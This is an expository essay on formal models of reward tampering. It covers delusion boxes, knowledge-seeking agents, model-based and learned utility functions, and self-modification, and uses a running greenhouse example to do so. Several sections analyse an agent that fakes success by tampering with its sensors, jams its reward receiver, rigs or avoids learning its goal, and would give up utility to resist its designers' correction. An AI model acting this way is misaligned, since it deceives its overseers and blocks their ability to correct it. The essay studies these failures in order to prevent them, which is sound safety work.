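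The usual model leaves the agent's calculations out of the environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment performs all of the agent's computations, so knowledge of the environment is harder to distinguish from knowledge of the agent's own thinking. An agent that wanted to learn about its whole environment could count the results of its own calculations as discoveries.

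### Traps and death

An agent might try to know everything by making its environment simpler. For example, it could lock itself in a dark cupboard, where it would see nothing whatever it did and could predict all its future observations perfectly. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this self-delusion is possible if one wrongly takes knowledge seeking to mean learning to predict all possible futures. A knowledge-seeking agent in his sense gives no value to locking itself in, because an observation it can already predict has an information gain of 0.

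Ring and Orseau consider a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever it sees something it did not predict. If it is replaced by a simpleton that always receives the same predictable input, the surprises end. The agent therefore has to survive, but it also has to keep exploring to find surprises. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker, unlike a reward maximiser, can't be reduced to a survival agent, although they expect danger to make it more timid.

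How timid it becomes depends on the measure. Suppose an agent can run one last experiment before it has nothing more to learn. A safe experiment has 32 equally likely results. A risky one has a probability of 1/2 of trapping the agent where it will see nothing new, and otherwise has 1,024 equally likely results. In an environment without chance:

| Experiment | Square utility | Shannon utility or information gain |
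|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.031 | 5 bits |
| Risky | −0.250 | 6 bits |

The Square agent chooses the safe experiment, while an agent that counts bits takes the risk. If there were more to learn later, an agent caught in the trap would lose those future bits too. Orseau and colleagues show that the information-gain agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

As an agent learns more, it may have less to lose. Suppose it can press a switch that will kill it with probability 1/2. If it survives, it gains 1 bit by learning that the switch was safe. If it dies, it observes nothing. Let F be the number of bits it can still expect to gain without pressing the switch, and suppose it can still gain them if it presses the switch and survives. Pressing is worth (1 + F)/2, so the agent should press the switch if F is less than 1. An agent that had learned almost everything it could would therefore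 take this risk without faking any knowledge.

*A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* goes further and argues that an agent that constantly looked for surprises could never evolve by natural selection, because it would soon destroy itself. The calculations above suggest that this claim is too strong for an agent that plans ahead and still has much to learn. It is more plausible for one that considers only the next observation.

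Caution can also keep an agent ignorant, though this is less likely for a knowledge seeker than for a reward maximiser. *AIXIjs* describes a reward maximiser that starts in a corner and believes that the neighbouring tiles are probably traps. It would lose 5 units of reward per step forever in a trap but only 1 by waiting, so it never moves and never finds out that the tiles are safe. Suppose a knowledge seeker in the same corner believes that a neighbouring tile is a trap with probability 0.9. It would learn nothing by staying, but it expects to gain at least 0.469 bits by stepping onto the tile and finding out, and it may then be able to explore the rest of the grid.

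### What the agents can prove to learn

The arguments about the delusion box don't settle whether an agent that starts out ignorant will learn to avoid using it constantly. Proofs about learning give some support for the view that it will. According to Leike and Hutter, the values of the Shannon and information-gain agents' policies almost surely converge to the best possible values in every deterministic computable environment. *AIXIjs* states the same kind of result for the Square agent. Orseau's original proof covers a class of horizon functions. *AIXIjs* also reports a similar result for the information-gain agent in environments that involve chance, where the proof for the Square and Shannon agents doesn't apply.

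The information-gain agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI eventually learns the value of its own policy but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that always used the delusion box to replace its observations would have little chance of learning what it would see without it, so the information-gain result suggests that a learning agent will not use the box all the time. However, the proof assumes that the agent's memory and program are safe from interference, and it doesn't cover an agent that edits its own beliefs.

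An agent can also converge to the best possible value while faking knowledge. That value is defined by the agent's own utility function, and a Shannon agent in front of a detuned television may do best by continuing to watch. A proof that an agent maximises its utility function can't show that the function measures what its designers wanted.

The results give little information about how long learning takes, and they require the true environment to be among those the agent considers. They also mean less in environments with traps. *AIXIjs* points out that once an agent falls into an inescapable trap with very low reward, every policy counts as optimal, because no policy can do better from there.

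An agent cannot always learn which environment it is in, even if it never forgets anything. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can distinguish this from the hypothesis that they will stay green. After Tuesday, the agent can consider the same hypothesis with a later date.

Another limit is computation. Leike and Hutter prove that, for finite horizons, a program can approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by improving its answer over time, but it can't generally tell when its answer is good enough. For a perfectly optimal policy, they prove only a weaker bound, and computing one may require solving problems no ordinary computer can solve. Any agent that people build will therefore have limited computing power, so its own calculations can surprise it.

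An agent can also seek knowledge only as a means to reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally maximises reward, but it switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. Exploring helps it find better rewards, but if it finds a delusion box, it has a reason to use the box once it returns to maximising reward.

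Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that explores more simply, by sometimes choosing an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted total reward, which it predicts directly, without a model of its environment. They prove that it can eventually come as close to the best possible reward as its designers choose, provided that its possible predictors include the correct one. Random choices can therefore replace knowledge seeking as a way to explore. This result doesn't affect whether a knowledge-seeking agent can fake knowledge, because the utility of Kim and Lee's agent is still a reward, which a delusion box can supply.

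## Utility functions that refer to the world or are learned

A knowledge-seeking agent that measures information gain has no lasting use for the delusion box, because it already knows what the box will show it. An agent whose utility depends on the air temperature has no use for the greenhouse lamp either, because the lamp leaves the air at 12 °C. If designers can build such an agent, knowledge isn't the only useful goal that resists faking. But the agent never has direct access to the air temperature and has to infer it from readings.

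### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate its utility from the state of that model. Let q be the model, h the history, and z a possible sequence of the model's internal states. Then:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In the greenhouse, z would include the air temperature. Suppose the agent is certain that the air is at 12 °C, switches on the lamp and reads 20 °C. If its model includes the lamp, the reading gives it no reason to revise its belief about the air, so its utility stays at 0.2. A function of the whole history can also treat the two kinds of 20 °C reading differently, but only if its writer knows about the lamp, whereas Hibbard's agent can learn about the lamp on its own.

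The agent has to learn a model before it can use one, so Hibbard gives it a separate utility function that motivates it to learn during a training period. The agent then adopts the most probable model, favouring shorter ones, and searches that model for something that matches a specification from its designers, which might be a description in words, a picture or a sound.

Hibbard's examples also show how an agent can discover a variable that it can hide from itself. The agent can overwrite its observations for a few steps and then stop. The observations usually return to the values they would have had without the interruption, so some variable in the environment must have kept updating in the meantime. In the greenhouse, the agent could switch the lamp on and off again. The thermometer would fall back to 12 °C much faster than a warm greenhouse could cool, which suggests that the thermometer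 and the air have separate temperatures.

In one of the examples, Hibbard calculates what the agent would lose by blocking its observations. We can imagine it as a greenhouse with a vent on each side. The wind blows from the east or the west, and chooses its direction at random every four hours. The agent has to decide an hour ahead which vent to open, and scores 1 if it opens the sheltered one and 0 otherwise. If it watches a weather vane, it can be sure of the direction in three hours out of four and has to guess in the other:

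3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 0.875

If the agent fixes the vane in one position, it has to guess every hour and scores 0.5 on average, so it leaves the vane alone.

Hibbard thinks this works in general because an agent needs accurate estimates of its environment to maximise a model-based utility function. This seems too strong. Accurate estimates help in these examples because the agent earns utility by matching its action to a variable. If lighting the stove is the best choice whatever the weather, an agent that cares about the air inside gains nothing from a better estimate of the outdoor temperature and loses nothing by covering the outdoor thermometer. Hibbard mentions a similar exception for environments without chance, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything it needs and so has no further reason to observe.

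However, an agent that loses nothing by covering its thermometer also gains nothing. To prevent faking, it is enough that tampering with a reading doesn't increase the agent's utility. Hibbard's examples go further, because tampering reduces the agent's utility.

### When the sensor is part of the goal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* identifies a class of utility functions for which tampering has no benefit. Divide the state of the environment into d, the condition of the agent's sensors, and s, everything else. If utility depends only on s, the expected utility of an action a is:

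Σ P(s, d | a) · u(s) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s)

Utility doesn't depend on the condition of the sensors, so the agent can't increase it just by changing them. It will still repair a sensor if it needs the information.

A utility function can refer to the world and still fall outside this class. The thermometer reading is as much a part of the greenhouse as the air is, but an agent whose utility depends on the reading will still switch on the lamp, however good its model is. Designers therefore have to make utility depend on something other than the agent's own instruments, as well as basing it on a model.

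A small dependence on the instruments does only limited harm. Suppose the agent scores the air temperature but gets a bonus of 0.05 when the thermometer reads 20 °C. In the original greenhouse problem, the lamp is then worth 0.25, much less than the stove's 0.7. If the agent could use both, it would let the air cool by almost half a degree to get the bonus. In general, if tampering can change the utility of any state of the world by at most ε, the agent will not sacrifice more than ε of utility for it.

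If we assume that the agent has a good model, goals about the air temperature, the number of living seedlings, or almost anything else outside its sensors are exceptions to the claim that knowledge is the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake. Unlike the goal of knowledge, these goals are easy to refute with a deliberate test.

### Utility that depends on the true environment

Designers could define utility for every environment the agent considers possible, instead of relying on one model. The utility function would then take two arguments, the history and the environment that produced it. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it has to average over the possibilities.

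For example, an earlier version of the greenhouse agent switched on the heater and still read 12 °C. It gave probability 0.75 to a broken heater and 0.25 to a stuck thermometer. If the air is at 20 °C in the second case, the agent's expected utility is:

0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.4

The average depends only on the history and the agent's prior, so we can also write it as an ordinary function of the history. Let μ be an environment and h a complete history:

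ū(h) = Σ_μ P(μ | h) · u(h, μ)

This function gives every policy the same expected utility as the original one, because:

Σₕ P(h) · ū(h) = Σ_μ P(μ) · Σₕ P(h | μ) · u(h, μ)

This may help explain how Wyeth and Hutter can claim that their version of AIXI, whose utility is a function of the history, covers Hibbard's proposal as well as the Square and Shannon agents. Their class of utility functions also includes discounted sums of rewards, which an agent can fake with a delusion box. The wider choice of functions lets a designer specify a goal about the world beyond the agent's sensors, but the designer still has to choose the right function.

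An agent of this kind can care about things it will never observe. Suppose the greenhouse has a sealed room without any sensors. A 10-bit program models the room as staying at 20 °C, a 13-bit program models it as staying at 2 °C, and both always produce the same observations. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if these are the only possibilities, the agent believes with probability 8/9 that the room is warm, and no later observation can change that probability. The agent can't fake its utility by altering a sensor, because the room has none, but its choices depend on a belief it can't check.

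Wyeth and Hutter must also decide how to assign utility when a hypothesis stops making predictions. One can interpret this as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. Under the second interpretation, the agent they study assumes the worst.

This choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending early is interpreted as death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

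If the gap means ignorance, the agent assumes that it will receive the lowest possible reward at every later step, which in this example is 1. The value v of always taking the risk then satisfies:

v = 1/2 · (1 + v/2) + 1/2 · 1

The first term covers the case where the reward arrives. The agent gets 2 · 1/2 = 1 and faces the same situation again, at half the weight. Solving the equation gives v = 4/3, so the risky action is now better. An observer who sees the agent take the risk needs to know how it treats missing predictions to tell whether the choice refutes a claim about its utility function.

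### Replacing the utility function

An agent whose utility function depends on the air temperature might still rewrite its own program so that the function always returns 1. Steve Omohundro called faked value "counterfeit utility". He argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it.

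Everitt and colleagues show that this argument depends on how the agent evaluates a change to itself. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't take into account that the change will affect its behaviour.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and foresees how its behaviour will change.

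Suppose the stove can keep the air at 17 °C indefinitely, and each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent lights the stove this hour and can also replace its utility function with the constant 1. With the constant function it would have no reason to tend the stove, so suppose it lets the fire go out and the air is back at 12 °C from the next hour on.

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of replacing it |
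|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 |
| Realistic | 7 | 2.5 |

Keeping the function yields 0.7 every hour, for a total of 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. The hedonistic agent expects 1 every hour if it changes its function, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent assumes it will go on tending the stove in either case, so it is indifferent and might change its function by accident. The realistic agent expects the change to yield 0.7 this hour and 0.2 in every later hour, for a total of 0.7 + 0.9 · 0.2/0.1 = 2.5, so it keeps its function.

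Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will always act optimally by its original utility function, even if it can rewrite itself at every step. The proof works by induction:

1. Suppose the agent's current version acts optimally by the original function.
2. Suppose a possible replacement would act worse after some observation that might come next.
3. The current version foresees this, and so gives the replacement a lower value than staying as it is.
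4. It therefore rejects the replacement, and whatever version it does choose also acts optimally.

The agent can still make harmless changes, for example to run faster, and can change what it would do in situations it will never reach. Hibbard had already proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement never needs to do so. But this result also applies to ignorant agents, which are safe only as long as they break ties in favour of staying the same. Everitt and colleagues don't need this assumption about ties for realistic agents.

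A hedonistic knowledge-seeking agent would also replace its goal with a function that always returns the highest possible value, so knowledge has no special advantage as a goal here.

A realistic agent can still tamper with its observations, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it will also resist correction. Suppose its utility function scores the thermometer and the grower wants to replace it with one that scores the air. The present function assigns 1 every hour to using the lamp, but only 0.7 to lighting the stove, which the agent would do after the correction. By that function, the agent would lose 0.9 · 0.3/0.1 = 2.7 units from the next hour on, so it would give up almost that much to prevent the correction.

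The proof also assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it. A real greenhouse controller might press a switch without realising that the switch erases part of its program. It would then make the ignorant agent's mistake even though it judges the future by its present goals.

### Learning what the grower wants

The grower may find it hard to write down a utility function, but she can show the agent what she wants or answer its questions. The agent can then start with several candidate functions and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. This gives the agent a new way to fake success, since it may be able to influence the evidence and end up with an easier goal.

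Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out two conditions meant to exclude this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let R̄(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after a complete history h, weighted by their probabilities. The condition is that the following sum is the same for every policy π, and that this remains true from any point in the agent's life:

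Σₕ P(h | π) · R̄(h)

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. Formally, each environment μ must have fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for the candidate reward functions R, such that:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that an agent can't expect an experiment to push its belief in a chosen direction. Whatever the agent does, its average belief about the environment stays the same, and so does its average belief about the reward function.

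Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Suppose the agent in the greenhouse can ask one of two owners, Ruth or Tom, which crop to prepare for, and treats the answer as final. Lettuce needs 12 °C and tomatoes need 20 °C. The air is at 12 °C and the stove can raise it to 17 °C, so the agent can get a utility of 1 if the answer is lettuce but at most 0.7 if it is tomatoes.

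| What the agent believes | Chance of lettuce if it asks Ruth | Chance of lettuce if it asks Tom | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Tom agree, and either crop is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either crop, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Ruth will say lettuce and Tom will say tomatoes | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

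In the second row, the agent can't make lettuce more likely by choosing whom to ask. But suppose that in the actual environment, Ruth would say lettuce and Tom would say tomatoes. The agent would become certain that lettuce is the right crop if it asked Ruth, and that tomatoes are if it asked Tom. No fixed fact about the environment fits both conclusions, so the process is influenceable.

In the third row, the agent picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it may even give up utility to do so. Suppose contacting Ruth reduces utility by 0.2 whichever crop is right, while asking Tom does not reduce it. The agent expects 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it asks Ruth and 0.7 if it asks Tom, so it asks Ruth. It would have done better by the lettuce function if it had asked Tom and left the air at 12 °C, which gives 1, and better by the tomato function if it had asked Tom and lit the stove. Armstrong and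 colleagues prove that riggable processes can lead the agent to act in ways that are certain to lose utility by every reward function it is learning about.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. The chance that it will want white to win is still one half, but now it only has to lose the game, which is much easier.

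The greenhouse agent could do something similar. Suppose a mild day and a frost are equally likely, and the grower has left a card with a target temperature for each. The target is 2 °C for a mild day and 20 °C for a frost. On a mild day the agent can't get the air below 12 °C, so it scores 0, and in a frost it can score 0.7 with the stove, for an average of 0.35. If it swaps the cards before the weather arrives, it can open the windows in either case and score 1. Each target still has a probability of one half.

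Armstrong and colleagues show that if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one. This result doesn't help with the cards, because the agent's actual set of environments still lets it reverse its instructions. They also describe a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

An agent can rig its goal even if everyone tells it the truth. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its goal should be lettuce, and it will pursue only the more probable goal. If it asks nothing, it pursues lettuce and scores 1. If it asks a reliable owner, there is a 0.4 probability that it will end up with the other goal and score 0.7. Its expected score from asking is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.88, so it prefers not to ask.

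An agent that weighted both goals by their probabilities would ask. Without an answer, its best choice is to leave the air at 12 °C, which is worth 1 for lettuce and 0.2 for tomatoes, or 0.68 on average. Asking raises this to 0.88. This agent has the same evidence and candidate functions as the first, but only the first has a reason to avoid learning the answer.

### Limiting how an agent can learn from reward

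A reward can also serve as evidence about what the grower wants. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that uses reward this way and a constraint that stops it from manipulating the evidence. The constraint is related to conservation of expected ethics, a principle Armstrong proposed in 2015 in work on motivated value selection. Under this principle, an agent's actions should not change its average belief about which utility function is right.

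Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the grower has planted tomatoes, which a frost would kill, or tulips, which need a cold spell. It gives tomatoes a probability of 2/3. The grower sees what happens and sends a reward equal to her own utility, with values that match the paper's chess example:

| Crop | Windows shut | Windows open |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 0 | −1 |
| Tulips | 0 | 1 |

If the agent opens the windows and leaves its reward receiver alone, it expects a value of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so it should keep them shut. But the agent might also be able to jam the receiver and make it always show 1. If it then opens the windows and treats the reward as genuine, it will conclude that the crop is tulips, for which open windows are worth 1. It therefore prefers to jam the receiver and open the windows, although it initially thought this would probably kill the crop.

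Learning from reward doesn't remove the motive for faking here. Once the agent has seen a reward r, the only candidate utility functions left are those that give the current state the value r. Its expected utility is therefore r, whatever probabilities it gives to these candidates. An agent that learns this way makes the same choices as one that just maximises its reward.

The proposed constraint compares two of the agent's predictions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will see a reward r in state s, and let C(r | s) be the probability that the grower's true utility function gives s the value r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every r:

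B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the receiver is jammed and the windows are open, the agent is certain to see 1, but the probability that the grower values this state at 1 is only 1/3, so the constraint rules the action out. If the receiver is intact, both probabilities are 1/3, and the agent may open the windows.

Under the constraint, the agent's average belief about a utility function u stays the same:

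Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The agent can still learn from the particular reward it sees. But when it compares actions, it values each one by the expected utility of the resulting states, weighting the candidate utility functions by their current probabilities. Opening the windows is worth −1/3 and keeping them shut is worth 0, so the agent keeps them shut.

Designers have to assign the candidate functions probabilities that match the agent's reward predictions whenever the receiver is intact, but they don't have to list every way of tampering with it. The paper suggests calculating the probabilities from a few states in which the designers know that nobody has tampered with the receiver.

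The paper tests this in a small simulation with ten candidate functions. The agent could choose any of five ordinary states, combined with any of four conditions of the receiver: intact, reversing every reward, always showing −3, or always showing 3. A reward maximiser always chose the receiver that showed 3. The constrained agent inferred accurate probabilities for the candidate functions from two states with an intact receiver. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed only states with an intact receiver.

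However, the constraint can fail to detect tampering if the possibilities are symmetrical. Suppose tomatoes and tulips are equally likely, and the agent reverses the sign of every reward. With the windows open, it expects to see 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, as it would with an intact receiver. The constraint therefore allows the reversal, and the agent learns the wrong crop. In the simulation, asymmetries in the probabilities usually ruled out the reversed receiver.

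The proof covers an agent that takes only one action, and that agent gains nothing by reversing the receiver. It might gain if it acted over several hours and the wrong crop were easier to look after. The paper leaves longer sequences of actions to future research.

The model also treats the grower's utility function as fixed, so it cannot represent an agent changing what she wants, for example by persuading her to switch to tulips. A candidate function that gives high utility to whatever the receiver shows is another difficulty, because it fits every reward the agent could ever see, genuine or fake, and the evidence can never count against it. The paper suggests that such functions might start with too little probability to matter.

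### How a program can refer to the air

All these proposals need something in the agent's program to represent the air temperature. Hibbard says explicitly that his utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model, not the corresponding variable in the world. Abram Demski describes the general problem as finding stable pointers to value.

Suppose the grower specifies the variable by giving the agent a record of past temperatures, all from hours when the lamp was off. The agent's model contains both the average temperature of the greenhouse air and the temperature of the air within a centimetre of the thermometer. These two variables fit the record equally well. If the agent picks the second, it will switch on the lamp, because the lamp really warms the air next to the thermometer.

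This agent has no false beliefs, and its goal concerns the air rather than the reading. It hasn't faked the utility function in its program, but it has faked the grower's goal, because the air around the plants is still at 12 °C.

The grower could add an hour with the lamp on to the record, which would rule out the temperature of the air next to the thermometer. But the record can only rule out variables that differed from the average temperature in at least one recorded hour. If a variable differs from the average only when the agent does something new, the agent has no evidence against it until then.

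The agent might do better to remain uncertain about which variable the grower meant. Suppose it gives probability p to the air next to the thermometer and 1 − p to the average temperature. The stove brings both to 17 °C and is worth 0.7 either way. The lamp is worth:

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p

The agent will choose the lamp only if p is above 0.625. If it had adopted the more probable variable, it would have chosen the lamp whenever p was above 0.5. Its uncertainty gives the grower some protection, provided the right variable is among the candidates and the agent can't influence the evidence about which one she meant.

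A knowledge-seeking agent can calculate its information gain without knowing what its hypotheses are about, so it doesn't need to find the air in its model. But if the grower wants it to learn about the air and not the pebbles, she has to tell it which hypotheses concern the air, which again requires finding the air in its model.
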